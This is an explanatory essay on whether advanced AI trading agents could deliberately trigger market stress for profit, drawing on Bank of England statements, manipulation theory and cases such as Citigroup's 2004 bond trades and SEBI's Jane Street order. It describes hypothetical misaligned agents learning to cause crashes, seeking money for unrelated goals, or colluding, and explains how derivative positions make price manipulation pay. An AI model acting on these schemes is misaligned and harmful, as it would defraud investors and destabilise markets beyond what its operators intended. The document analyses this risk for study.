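# Could advanced AI agents deliberately trigger market stress to gain resources?

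## Market stress, who gains from it, and how an AI could cause it

Market stress is a period when prices fall or swing sharply, trading becomes costly and some firms struggle to raise cash. Most investors lose money in such a period, but a few make money because they hold positions that gain when prices fall. Rules against market abuse exist partly to stop those few from causing the fall themselves. Central bankers have begun to ask whether an advanced AI system could cause a wave of forced selling, a rush of withdrawals or a crash to make a profit, either on a person's orders or in pursuit of its own goals.

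Suppose a trader borrows one million shares in a company and sells them at £10 each. The trader now has £10 million and owes the lender a million shares. If the price falls to £8, the trader can buy a million shares for £8 million, return them and keep £2 million, less a fee for the loan. This is an ordinary bet that the price will fall. But after placing the bet, the trader could deliberately push the price down to £8 and profit from the fall, either by spreading a false story that the company cannot pay its debts or by selling enough additional shares.

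To profit from causing market stress, an AI would need a position that gains when prices fall and a way to make them fall. The scheme is less profitable than it looks, because pushing a price down costs money and buying back a million shares tends to push it up again.

### Basic terms

The trader in the example holds a short position, which gains value when a price falls. A trader can take a short position by borrowing shares and selling them, or by using a derivative, a contract whose payoff depends on the price of something else. For instance, an option to sell a share at £9 pays off if the share trades below £9. A future, which fixes today the price of a later sale, can serve the same purpose.

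How far the trader's own selling moves the price depends on liquidity, which is how easily large amounts of an asset can be traded without moving its price. A million shares may be a small part of a large company's daily trading but far more than a small company's shares usually trade in a day. The price change that a trade causes, called its price impact, is temporary if the price recovers afterwards and permanent if it does not, perhaps because other traders conclude that the seller knew something. That difference can determine whether a trader who must buy the shares back makes a profit.

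The trader above could use trade-based manipulation, which means buying or selling to move a price and profit from the move itself, or information-based manipulation, which means moving the price by spreading false or misleading claims.

A small fall in an asset's price can lead to a larger one when investors have borrowed to buy it. Leverage measures this borrowing as assets divided by the owner's own capital. Suppose a hedge fund (a private investment fund that often trades with borrowed money) buys £100 million of bonds with £10 million of its own money and £90 million of loans. Its leverage is 10. If bond prices fall by 5%, the bonds are worth £95 million but the fund still owes £90 million, so its capital halves to £5 million and its leverage rises to 19. The lenders may then make a margin call, a demand for more collateral after a position has lost value. To return to a leverage of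 10 by selling alone, the fund would have to sell £45 million of bonds, almost half of what it owns, assuming its own sales don't lower the price further.

A fire sale is a quick sale at a discount by an owner who must raise cash or cut debt. When the assets are bonds, the sale lowers their price for every other leveraged owner, who may then receive margin calls too. A run works in a similar way on banks and funds that promise people their money back on demand. Many people withdraw at once because each fears that the others will do so first, and a bank cannot repay everyone in an afternoon even if it could do so over five years.

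The fund in the example is forced to sell because prices have fallen. This makes it a positive-feedback trader, one that buys after prices rise and sells after they fall. Other traders do this by choice because they follow trends. Both kinds are useful to a manipulator because their trades extend a price move that the manipulator only had to start.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and making those that scored well more likely. In Q-learning, a simple form, the program estimates the value of each action in each situation and corrects the estimate after every try. For a system that trades, the obvious score is profit. A trading agent is an AI system that chooses and places trades without a person approving each one. It might be trained by reinforcement learning, or it might be a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with access to a brokerage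 account.

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move beyond a set limit. A kill switch cancels a single trading system's orders and stops that system from sending more.

### Three routes to deliberate stress

The simplest route is misuse, meaning harm that an AI does because a person directs it to. For example, a fund manager, a criminal group or a government tells an AI system to drive down a price, or to write and spread a false story, and collects the profit. The person acts deliberately, in the everyday sense of the word, whether or not the AI recognises the purpose of its instructions. The AI may let one person do work that once took a team of accomplices.

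An AI agent could learn to cause market stress without being ordered to if its training reward favours that behaviour. Imagine a firm that trains a trading agent by reinforcement learning and rewards it for profit. During training, the agent happens to sell into a falling market while holding a short position. The fall deepens, the agent makes a large profit, and training makes it more likely to repeat those actions. The agent needs no plan or internal representation of a crash. Its behaviour is deliberate only in the sense that it exists because stress was profitable, and that further training would remove it if stress stopped being profitable. This is a weak sense of the word, but it still distinguishes the case from an accident, in which the system gains nothing from the fall. The case is also an example of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI pursues and what its developers or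 users intended, because the developers wanted profit from trading well but rewarded profit from any source.

An agent might also pursue a goal that has nothing to do with markets and seek money because it buys computing power and other people's work. If such an agent works out that an action would make a price fall, takes a short position and then acts, it has caused stress deliberately in nearly the full human sense, because it foresaw the outcome and chose its steps to bring it about. This is also misalignment, but unlike a learned trading habit, it doesn't require the agent to have traded during training. The agent could get the idea from a textbook, so a developer who watched it only in a simulated market might see nothing odd.

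Real cases could fall between misuse and misalignment. Someone might tell a language-model agent to make as much money as possible by Friday and not ask how it will do so. The agent would then be choosing the method for a goal the person set. Whether this counts as misuse or misalignment depends on whether the person would have objected to the method on finding out.

### Stress that nobody wants

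Most official writing about AI and market stress concerns accidents, such as what regulators call herding. Suppose fifty funds each use a trading agent built on the same underlying model. When bad news arrives, all fifty agents interpret it the same way and sell within a minute, and the price collapses. None of the funds held a short position, and all of them lose money. Each agent did roughly what its owner wanted, and the harm came from so many agents selling at the same time.

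Market stress can arise without AI. The Financial Policy Committee, the body within the Bank of England (the UK's central bank) that watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, described two examples from 2026. After conflict broke out in the Middle East in late February, hedge funds that were cutting their leverage amplified swings in UK government bond yields, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). (A bond's yield rises as its price falls.) The next *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) cites market intelligence that similar deleveraging contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. The committee did not suggest that anyone had set out to cause either move.

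A deliberate fall and an accidental one can look identical on a price chart. The difference is whether the seller would still have sold without profiting from the fall, as the fifty funds would have and the trader with the borrowed shares would not.

Accidental and deliberate market stress are connected. When many agents sell together, a single short seller needs a smaller push to drive prices down, so anything that makes accidents more likely probably also makes attacks cheaper.

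### Where the worry came from

In an influential speech at the University of Exeter in May 2024, Jonathan Hall, a former trader and an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, set out the idea that a trading algorithm might come to favour instability. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) described two imaginary algorithms built on deep neural networks, which are layered statistical models that learn from very large amounts of data.

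Hall named one of them Val, for value trading. Val learns from past prices and economic data what an asset should be worth, then buys when the price is lower and sells when it is higher. In calm times this makes markets more efficient. Hall saw two ways it could go wrong. The first is that neural networks can be brittle. In 2014, researchers showed that a change to a picture of a panda too slight for a person to notice could make a network label it a gibbon with high confidence. Hall asked whether a tiny change in market prices, accidental or malicious, could similarly flip a signal from "buy" to "strong sell". The second is that if Val outperformed human traders, capital would flow to Val and similar models until much of the market held similar positions with rising leverage. Hall compared this with the years before 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included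 Nobel laureates, nearly collapsed and the US Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

Val does not profit from stress. At worst it is the thing that breaks, or the thing that an attacker pushes on.

The other algorithm, Flo, studies who is about to buy or sell and which traders are forced to. If an asset is already cheap but Flo predicts more selling, Flo sells too, pushing the price further below fair value. Hall argues that sudden shifts in supply and demand hurt Val, while Flo can learn to benefit from them, which gives it a reason to make them larger or more frequent. In the extreme case, an unstable market would be the most profitable for Flo, and it would amplify any outside shock. This behaviour might appear only once a shock had arrived, so nobody would see it on a normal day.

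How plausible this is depends a lot on how Flo trains. A program that trains on recorded prices can learn that crashes are profitable for anyone holding a short position. But it cannot learn from those prices that it is able to start a crash, because its own trades do not change them. Hall had a different set-up in mind, a market of other learning agents that react to Flo's orders, where it is at least possible for Flo to discover this. Economists have run experiments on whether algorithms do so in practice.

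The speech was an extended thought experiment about future systems, and Hall said that it did not describe anything visible in markets at the time. Hall cited a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM, which had found that proprietary trading firms used machine learning widely, but mostly in the form of linear and logistic regression, methods far simpler than Flo. Hall also noted that human traders already have an incentive to amplify shocks, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority addresses through market-abuse rules. Hall therefore suggested stop limits, human oversight with a kill switch, and training on the regulator's rule book. Hall also wanted tests of whether an algorithm had come to value compliance itself "rather than just not getting caught".

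Eleven months later the full committee adopted the idea in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), a paper on AI in the financial system. It wrote that models might discover that they can earn more in periods of stress, and might then "take actions actively to increase the likelihood of such events". This is almost exactly the trained-for-profit route, and it is stated more plainly than most of Hall's speech, which focused on amplifying a shock that started elsewhere. The committee added that more autonomous models might exploit weaknesses in other firms' trading strategies in ways that trigger price moves, and that collusion or other manipulation might emerge without the human manager intending it or knowing about it.

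The committee cited no case or experiment to support its sentence about stress. It described the danger within a scenario where firms give advanced models much more freedom than they had at the time. Trading firms and hedge funds that used neural networks mostly ran them as rules-based systems with a person in the loop. Firms were experimenting with autonomous strategies, but good data were scarce in many markets, and the models could behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those they were trained on. The committee wrote more about correlated positions than about deliberate action. It also thought AI might steady markets, for example through better risk management that could leave fewer leveraged firms exposed to a sudden price move.

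The same paper covers people who would use AI to do harm elsewhere, under cyberattack and fraud, but the committee did not discuss an attacker who also bets on the market's reaction. Neither the committee nor Hall considered an agent that wants money for a purpose outside the market. Hall did retell the story of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that ruins the world in pursuit of a trivial goal, to illustrate what a badly chosen reward can do.

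### The official view since then

In October 2025 Hall told the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that oversees the Bank, that the Bank saw no systemic risk at that time from the use of AI in financial markets (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Hall said the dangers to monitor were herding and closer links between key parts of the system, such as trading in UK government bonds. *AI in finance not a systemic risk yet but needs monitoring* (Gerace, 2025) reported the same evidence with the caveat that constant vigilance was necessary. Systemic risk means a threat to the financial system as a whole, so Hall's statement does not rule out individual algorithms misbehaving on a smaller scale.

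The members of Parliament thought the authorities were too passive and accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that it was running scenario analysis and simulations, which would concentrate on herding. The Bank expressed more concern in its written reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, than Hall had in evidence. It wrote that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms planned to deploy more advanced AI, and that the Financial Policy Committee had asked for further work on AI agents in payments and markets.

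Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, also warned of herding in *Agents of change* (2026), her speech to the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra in June 2026. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026) quoted her as saying that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded in the same way to similar prompts. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the Bank was looking at guardrails, including kill switches for trading.

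The committee's July 2026 report has a short passage on trading by AI agents. The Bank of England found that trading firms were using more autonomous systems mainly for research, help with coding, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, not for fully autonomous trading. The committee expected that to change if AI systems began to outperform older models in testing. Firms might then rely on them directly, markets might adjust to news at a different speed, and the risk of correlated behaviour would grow. The committee asked whether regulators could detect and contain such collective behaviour. The passage does not mention agents that seek out stress, but it explicitly builds on the April 2025 framework, so the committee has shifted its emphasis to correlated behaviour without withdrawing the earlier sentence.

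The Bank is studying the matter with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. Their work, called Project Logos, uses a simulated market in which language-model agents act as portfolio managers. Such a simulation could show whether agents herd, but it could reveal deliberate behaviour only if the agents can hold short positions and their trades move the simulated prices.

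Hall returned to the subject in November 2026 with a warning closer to the one from 2024. According to Jakubowski's (2026) summary of Hall's remarks in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity. Collusion goes further than herding, since the agents would gain from acting together, but it falls short of an agent starting a crash to profit from it.

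The committee's November report came two weeks later. In the Bank of England summary, the committee wrote that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and in groups, but it tied those incidents to cyber and operational risks, not to trading for profit. On markets, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes a risk from collective behaviour. Many agents that respond to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to react, even if every agent works as intended. Because that scenario doesn't require any agent to malfunction, it concerns an accident rather than misalignment.

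The Bank's published concern in 2026 is mainly herding. Deliberate action appears in a sentence from 2025 and, more faintly, in Hall's remarks about collusion. One likely reason is that hedge funds already herd, and AI would only have to make the herding faster or more uniform. An agent that learns to cause stress needs more freedom than most firms yet grant. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, Business Quarter reported. Some 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all financial services, so they are at best a rough guide to trading.

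The survey's figures are no guide to misuse, because they count what financial firms choose to report about their own systems. Someone could bet against a bank's shares and then have a language model write and spread a false report about the bank. That person would not need an autonomous trading agent and would not be among the survey's respondents.

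## When moving a price makes money

The £2 million profit in the earlier example doesn't account for the short seller's own effect on the price. Selling the shares pushes the price down, buying them back pushes it up, and in the simplest model of a market the two effects cancel out.

### Why selling and buying back earns nothing

Suppose every million shares sold permanently lowers the price by £1, and every million bought raises it by £1. A trader sells two million shares in small lots. The first lot sells at about £10 a share and the last at about £8, so the average is £9 and the sale brings in £18 million. The trader then buys the shares back in small lots as the price climbs from £8 to £10. The average is again £9, so the purchase costs £18 million. The trader therefore loses money overall after paying brokers' fees, the charge for borrowing the shares and the gap between buying and selling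 prices.

In symbols, let p be the starting price, Q the number of shares and λ the lasting fall in price per share sold.

- Selling Q shares brings in Q × (p − λQ/2).
- Buying them back costs Q × (p − λQ + λQ/2), which is the same amount.

The profit before costs is zero whatever the size of Q, so a richer manipulator does no better than a poor one. Trading faster makes the result worse. If the trader sold all two million shares in one order and the buyers demanded the full discount at once, the sale would fetch £8 a share. Buying them back in a single order would cost £10 a share, for a loss of £4 million.

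Huberman and Stanzl generalized this arithmetic in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004). They imagined a trader who has no opinion about where a price is heading and knows only how trades move it. They defined price manipulation as a series of trades that starts and ends with no holding and has a positive expected profit. They also distinguished an order's effect on its own price from its lasting effect on later prices. They proved that if the lasting effect follows the same rule at all times, manipulation is possible unless that effect is proportional to the size of the trade. Proportional impact rules out manipulation as long as the price each order gets also includes at least half of that order's lasting effect, as it does for the small lots above.

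The proof shows how a trader could exploit each departure from the rule. Suppose that the lasting impact of an order grew with the square root of its size, and that a single share moved the price by 1p. A trader who sold 100 shares one at a time would push the price down by 100p and receive, on average, about 50p a share less than the starting price. Buying all 100 back in one order would raise the price by only 10p, so the trader would pay 90p a share less than the starting price and gain about 40p a share. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) showed that software can find such round trips too, at least in a simulated market.

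Huberman and Stanzl did not think real markets allow traders to profit this way. They argued that a market that did could not last, because a trader would want to repeat the manipulation without limit, and that studies which seem to find price impact of this kind have probably left something out. Their theorem gives the conditions under which manipulation fails, but it does not show that a particular market meets them at a particular time.

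### Ways around the result

The theorem assumes that liquidity stays constant. Huberman and Stanzl gave an example in which it doesn't, and their example also works in reverse, with the trader selling first. Suppose an asset starts at £10. In each of the first two periods, selling one unit lowers the price by £1, and in the third period the market is so deep that trades don't move the price. The trader sells one unit at £9 and another at £8, then buys two units back at £8 each, for a profit of £1. If the trader sells q units in each of the first two periods and buys them all back in the third, the profit is q², so doubling the quantities quadruples the profit. Market stress can produce roughly this pattern, because liquidity drops when prices fall and recovers later. A trader who sells while liquidity is low can buy back at a profit if liquidity recovers before the price does.

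Other traders may also help push the price. In the earlier example, where trading a million shares moves the price by £1, the manipulator sells a million shares at an average of £9.50, and the price falls from £10 to £9. Positive-feedback traders, some following a trend and some forced to sell, then sell another million, and the price falls to £8. The manipulator buys back a million shares at an average of £8.50 as the price rises to £9, and makes £1 million. But if bargain hunters respond to the first fall by buying half a million shares, the price rises to £9.50, and the manipulator has to buy back at an average of £10 and loses £500,000.

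The most dependable way around the theorem is to hold a larger position somewhere else. Suppose that a trader holds a derivative that pays £1 for every £1 fall in a share, on five million shares, and that it settles at this afternoon's closing price. The share stands at £10. The trader sells one million shares at an average of £9.70 and the price closes at £9.50. The next day the trader buys the million back at an average of £9.90. The shares have lost the trader £200,000. The derivative has paid 50p on five million shares, or £2.5 million, which leaves £2.3 million. If D is the size of the derivative position,

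profit ≈ D × price move − trading costs.

The price doesn't have to stay down. If it recovered completely a second after the close, the trader would have sold at about £9.75 on average and would have to buy back at about £10.25, losing 50p, the whole price move, on each of a million shares. The derivative gained the same 50p on each of five million. In this model, the scheme makes money whenever D is comfortably larger than the number of shares needed to move the price, even when the price impact is purely temporary. Huberman and Stanzl's main theorem applies to a trader who starts and ends with no position in a single market and has no outside bet.

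The hard part is getting D. Someone has to take the other side of five million shares' worth of derivatives, and a dealer who does so will usually sell shares as a hedge, which moves the price before the trader is ready. Large derivative orders also have their own price impact. So the scheme needs an asset whose price is cheap to move and a deep market in bets on that asset, which is an unusual combination. The trader who emptied the cryptocurrency exchange Mango Markets in 2022 found such a combination. According to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026), SEBI, the Indian securities regulator, alleged another case in September 2026, accusing two related firms of distorting prices with futures trades to profit on options in smaller, less liquid stocks.

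### How much money it takes to move a price

Researchers who study large orders have found a rule of thumb that holds surprisingly well, called the square-root law:

price move ≈ daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume).

An order worth 1% of a day's trading moves the price by about a tenth of daily volatility, which is the typical size of a day's price change. An order worth 4% moves it by about a fifth, so doubling the move takes four times the money.

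The best test of the square-root law is Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), which used almost eight years of records covering every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They combined each account's successive orders in the same direction into one large order and measured how far the price had moved by the end of it. Across 2,299 sets of stock data, the exponent averaged 0.489, close to the 0.5 of an exact square root, and they attributed most of the scatter to limited samples. The law also includes a multiplier, which averaged 0.84, so the formula above slightly overstates the move by leaving it out. Earlier studies drew on scattered data sets and gave less consistent results. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011), for example, cites exponents of about 0.5 for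 Madrid and 0.7 for London.

A major share index might have $500 billion of shares and futures traded each day and a daily volatility of 1%, to use round numbers for illustration. Pushing the index down by half a percent would then take a sell order worth a quarter of the day's trading, or $125 billion. Because the price falls as the order is filled, the seller would receive on average about a third of a percent less than the starting price, a loss of some $420 million. If the price recovers before the seller buys back, buying back costs about as much again. Using futures would let the seller put down only a fraction of the $125 billion as collateral, but would not avoid the loss.

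For a small company's shares, with $2 million traded daily and a daily volatility of 4%, the same half-percent move takes about $31,000 of selling, four million times less than for the index, and costs the seller roughly $100. A 4% fall takes $2 million of selling, a full day's turnover, and costs about $53,000 during the sale. Almost anyone with a brokerage account could afford the half-percent move, but the potential profit is very small because few people will sell large derivative positions on such a company.

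These calculations apply the law beyond the conditions where it is well supported. The price impact of very small orders is closer to proportional to their size. Sato and Kanazawa counted only stocks with more than 100,000 large orders in the data, so applying the law to the small company is an extrapolation, as is applying it to any order as big as a day's trading. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), a follow-up to the Tokyo work, reports that the law holds even for single orders if the market has had time to absorb them. An order executed in seconds may move the price much further. The law also describes an average over ordinary days. In a crisis, daily volume is a poor guide to how many buyers are left, so an attacker who waited for a crisis might need far less money than the formula implies.

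The square-root law is compatible with a market that nobody can manipulate by trading in one asset alone. Huberman and Stanzl showed that impact which isn't proportional to size invites manipulation, but their condition applies only to the lasting part of impact, and much of the square-root impact fades after the order ends. Whether manipulation is possible also depends on how the impact fades. Gatheral (2009), in *Price manipulation in models of the order book*, reported that if impact decays exponentially, it has to be proportional to size to rule out manipulation, while slower decay leaves room for other shapes. Mastromatteo, Bouchaud and their co-authors (2014) then built a model that produces square-root impact and proved that no round trip in it makes money. These results don't rule out manipulation by a trader who holds a larger bet in a linked market.

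### Lies, actions and damage to the firm

Trading is only one way to move a price. In *Stock-Price Manipulation* (1992), Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale distinguish action-based manipulation from the trade-based and information-based kinds. An action-based manipulator does something that changes the asset's actual or perceived value. In their example, the managers of American Steel and Wire sold the company's shares short around 1900, closed its mills, bought the shares back after the price fell and then reopened the mills.

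The limits on profiting from a round trip don't apply to actions and lies, because the manipulator doesn't rely on selling to push the price down. The short position can be modest and the price impact of buying it back small. A cyberattack on a company by someone who has bet against its shares would be action-based in this scheme, and a forged report about its accounts would be information-based. Regulators have long banned both in most markets. Allen and Gale mainly studied whether trade-based manipulation could work at all, and showed that it could if other investors can't tell an uninformed trader from an informed one. A large purchase then looks like a sign of good news, the price rises, and the uninformed trader sells before the truth comes out. Huberman and Stanzl point out that this depends on a limit on how much people can trade, which keeps others from competing the profit away.

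In *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (2008), Itay Goldstein and Alexander Guembel describe a way to profit from moving a price that suits short sellers in particular. It depends on managers learning from their own company's share price. Suppose a company's shares are worth £10 if it builds a new factory and £9 if it doesn't. A speculator who knows nothing about the factory sells the shares short. The price falls, and the managers cancel a good project because they think the seller may know something. Their mistake reduces the shares' real value to £9, so the speculator can buy them back at a profit without waiting for anyone else to make a mistake.

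This doesn't work in reverse. A speculator who buys shares to drive the price up may encourage the managers to build a bad factory, which lowers the value of the speculator's own shares. Goldstein and Guembel therefore saw a reason to treat short selling with more suspicion than buying. Their argument assumes that managers take the share price seriously and have no better information of their own, so it fits a firm deciding on an uncertain investment better than one paying its monthly bills. More generally, when a fall in price does real damage, the price doesn't bounce back when the manipulator buys, so buying wipes out much less of the profit from the fall.

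### Citigroup's two minutes in August 2004

On the morning of 2 August 2004, traders in Citigroup's London office bought bond futures, which helped lift bond prices. They then sold more than €11 billion of eurozone government bonds in about two minutes, mostly on MTS, an electronic market for dealers. Bond prices dropped sharply, and some dealers stopped quoting prices. Within about an hour of the sale, Citigroup bought back roughly €4 billion of bonds at the lower prices.

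A sale that size would normally drive down the seller's own price, as in the round trip. Citigroup avoided this because MTS required dealers to keep quoting prices for large amounts of many bonds. The bank's orders hit many of those quotes at almost the same moment, before the dealers could lower them, so it sold at the old price and the market adjusted afterwards. This breaks Huberman and Stanzl's condition that an order should bear at least half of its lasting impact. In the earlier example, a trader who could sell all two million shares at £10 before the price fell to £8, and then buy them back at an average of £9, would make £2 million.

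Citigroup's profit was £9.96 million, only a little over a tenth of a percent of the value of the bonds it sold. In June 2005 the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's regulator, made the bank give up that profit and pay a £4 million penalty. The regulator faulted the bank for a lack of skill, care and diligence and for weak controls, but did not charge it with market abuse. German prosecutors looked at the futures trades and dropped the case. The theory fits the episode well, but the episode is discouraging as a model for an attack, because the traders needed one of the world's largest balance sheets and a peculiar market rule to make such a small profit.

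### Jane Street in India

In an interim order on 3 July 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused Jane Street, an American firm that trades with its own money, of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares. The order's findings are not final, but it is the most detailed public account of an alleged scheme that used a linked market. The National Stock Exchange of India circulated it to members as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

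Most traders in Bank Nifty options took the index as given, though its level was set in the much smaller market for the underlying bank shares. On 17 January 2024, when weekly options expired, turnover in the options was 353 times turnover in the shares, by a SEBI calculation that converted the options to an equivalent holding in the index. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded the shares of all three of the largest banks in the index.

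That morning the index had opened more than 3% down after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. According to SEBI, Jane Street did the following:

1. Between 9.15 and 11.47 it bought ₹43.7 billion of the banks' shares and futures, which supported the index.
2. Over the same period it used options to add a bet against the index equivalent to ₹321 billion, 7.3 times as large. With the index propped up, it could make that bet on better terms.
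3. From 11.49 until the close it sold nearly all the shares and futures, which pushed the index down. It lost money on those trades and made more on the options.

In this case, the formula's D is 7.3 times the position that moves the price. January 17 was the firm's most profitable day in Bank Nifty options, with a gain of ₹7.3 billion. From January 2023 to March 2025 the group made ₹433 billion on Indian index options and lost ₹77 billion on shares, stock futures and index futures. SEBI called only ₹48.4 billion ($570 million) unlawful, out of the $4.3 billion in trading gains that Fortune (2025) reported.

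In judging how far the purchases moved the index, SEBI put most weight on the first eight minutes, when Jane Street bought ₹5.7 billion of the six largest banks' shares and futures and the index rose by about 600 points, or 1.3%. SEBI attributed the rise largely to the firm's buying. The square-root law gives a much smaller estimate. Turnover in the 12 banks' shares and stock futures that day was about ₹728 billion, so the purchases should have moved the index by about 40 points if daily volatility was 1%, or about 120 points if it was 3%. A burst of orders at the opening could well have had a larger effect, but much of the rise was probably an ordinary rebound after a steep fall.

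SEBI's own measure doesn't show where the price would have been without Jane Street. SEBI added up every small price change at the moment of a Jane Street trade and compared the total with the same figure for everyone else's trades. For ICICI Bank, a share that cost less than ₹1,000, the firm's total was plus ₹1,653 and the rest of the market's was minus ₹1,659. Totals larger than the share price show that the firm bought aggressively and that other traders pushed the price back down nearly every time.

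But the alleged scheme could have made money from a much smaller move than 600 points. SEBI calculated that in those eight minutes the firm built a bet against the index worth ₹87.5 billion. If its buying lifted the index by just 0.1%, the firm could enter that bet on terms about ₹87 million better, while a 0.1% loss on the shares would cost it under ₹6 million. When D is 15 times the size of the purchase, a small push is enough to make a profit, and it is also very hard to prove.

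Moneylife's *Jane Street Accused of Massively Rigging India's Derivatives Market* (2025) notes that Jane Street immediately disputed the findings and told its staff that the trading was basic index arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling its equivalent where it is expensive. Arbitrage normally pairs positions of similar size, so the 7.3-to-1 ratio is hard to reconcile with that description, at least for the whole position. The firm has stronger arguments. Its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that the banks' shares rose or fell regardless of its trading and had risen when it sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). This doesn't rule out an effect, since a price can rise while someone is holding it back, but it makes manipulation harder for SEBI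 to prove. The firm also says that earlier surveillance reports by the exchange and SEBI's own staff found no manipulation, according to Kochuveedan's *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (2026). Those reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, including 17 January.

SEBI's choice of days is also open to question, because 17 of the 18 days it analysed came from the firm's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options. The index will tend to have moved in the firm's favour on such days, whatever the cause. SEBI acknowledged that profits alone are not evidence of wrongdoing and said it relied on the trading patterns. It found the pattern of 17 January on 15 of the 18 days. For the other three, it alleged that heavy trading late on an expiry day had shifted the index's closing level, which determines how much options pay.

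SEBI said the main restrictions of the trading ban would lapse once the ₹48.4 billion was in escrow, according to a July 2025 circular from the National Stock Exchange of India. Jane Street deposited the money but had not resumed trading in India by October 2026, Deccan Chronicle reported. The appeal has so far been about documents. The firm wants order logs identifying its counterparties, while SEBI says it already has enough material and should explain its trading, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on the request, and SEBI told it that the case was still under investigation, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

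## Profiting from forced sales

Citigroup had to sell more than €11 billion of bonds to push prices down briefly. In a market where many investors trade with borrowed money, forced sales by others could cause most of such a drop.

### How a fire sale feeds itself

A fund with assets of 100 and debt of 90 has capital of 10, so its leverage is 10. Suppose its lenders allow no more than that. If the price of its assets falls by 2%, the assets are worth 98, the debt is still 90 and the capital is 8, which supports assets of only 80. The fund must sell 18 and use the cash to repay debt.

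Now suppose that every 10 sold lowers the price by 1%. Selling 18 lowers it by another 1.8%, so the fund loses 1.44 on the 80 it still owns. Its capital drops to 6.56, and it has to sell about 13 more, which lowers the price again.

| Round | Price fall | Fund's loss | Forced sale | Capital left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0 | 18.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.4 | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.9 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
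| 4 | 0.8% | 0.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.2 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| All later rounds | 0.3% | 0.2 | 1.5 | 4.9 |

By the end, the price is 6.4% below where it started, more than three times the original fall. The fund has sold 46 of assets and lost about half its capital.

A fund that keeps its leverage at L has to sell assets worth L − 1 times whatever it loses. If each unit sold lowers the price by a fraction k, and the fund still holds H, then each unit sold forces a further sale of (L − 1) × k × H. In the second round, this is 9 × 0.001 × 80 = 0.72. Each round of sales is smaller than the last because this number is below 1, and the number keeps falling as the fund shrinks.

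With a second, identical fund in the market, the number doubles to 1.44. Each fund now sells 18, then 26, then 24, before its sales shrink. The same 2% shock leads to a 17% fall, and each fund loses about 90% of its capital. The fall is larger because both funds own the same asset, even though neither is more reckless than before.

Buyers usually appear before a spiral gets this far, and most funds keep some slack below their limits, so a 2% fall often forces nobody to sell. But once a fund has reached its limit, selling is prudent for the fund even though it harms the market. *With leverage comes responsibility* (Hall, 2023) describes this tension between deleveraging and financial stability.

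The example also keeps the lenders' limit fixed at 10, but lenders often tighten their terms in a crisis. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* models how this makes the crisis worse. A trader can borrow most of an asset's price but must put up the rest, the margin, from its own capital. When prices swing, lenders may not know whether the cause is bad news about the asset or just a shortage of buyers, so they expect more swings and demand more margin. Traders then hold less, the market becomes less liquid, prices swing more, and margins rise again. In October 1987, the margin on one stock-index futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000.

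If the lenders in the worked example cut the permitted leverage from 10 to 8 after the first 2% fall, the fund's capital of 8 would support assets of only 64. It would have to sell 34 at once instead of 18.

Lenders can also steady a market. If they know a price is low only because buyers are temporarily scarce, they may ask for less margin, since the asset has less room to fall. But in the model a market can often settle in either a liquid or an illiquid state, and a small loss can tip it from one to the other. An attacker would find it hard to predict which state a given push would produce.

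### Selling alongside the victim

*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) describes how a trader can profit just from knowing that someone else must sell. The model has a few large traders, whose orders move the price and who can each hold only a limited amount of the asset. It also has many long-term investors, who will hold more of the asset only at a lower price and don't try to profit from short-term swings. One of the large traders gets into difficulty and has to sell everything, and the other large traders know this.

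In their numerical example, two traders each hold eight shares and can hold at most ten. The price is 116, and each share sold lowers it by 1. One trader must now sell all eight.

If the other trader waits, the victim's selling lowers the price from 116 to 108, so the victim receives an average of 112 a share. The other trader then buys two shares to reach its limit, and the price settles at 110.

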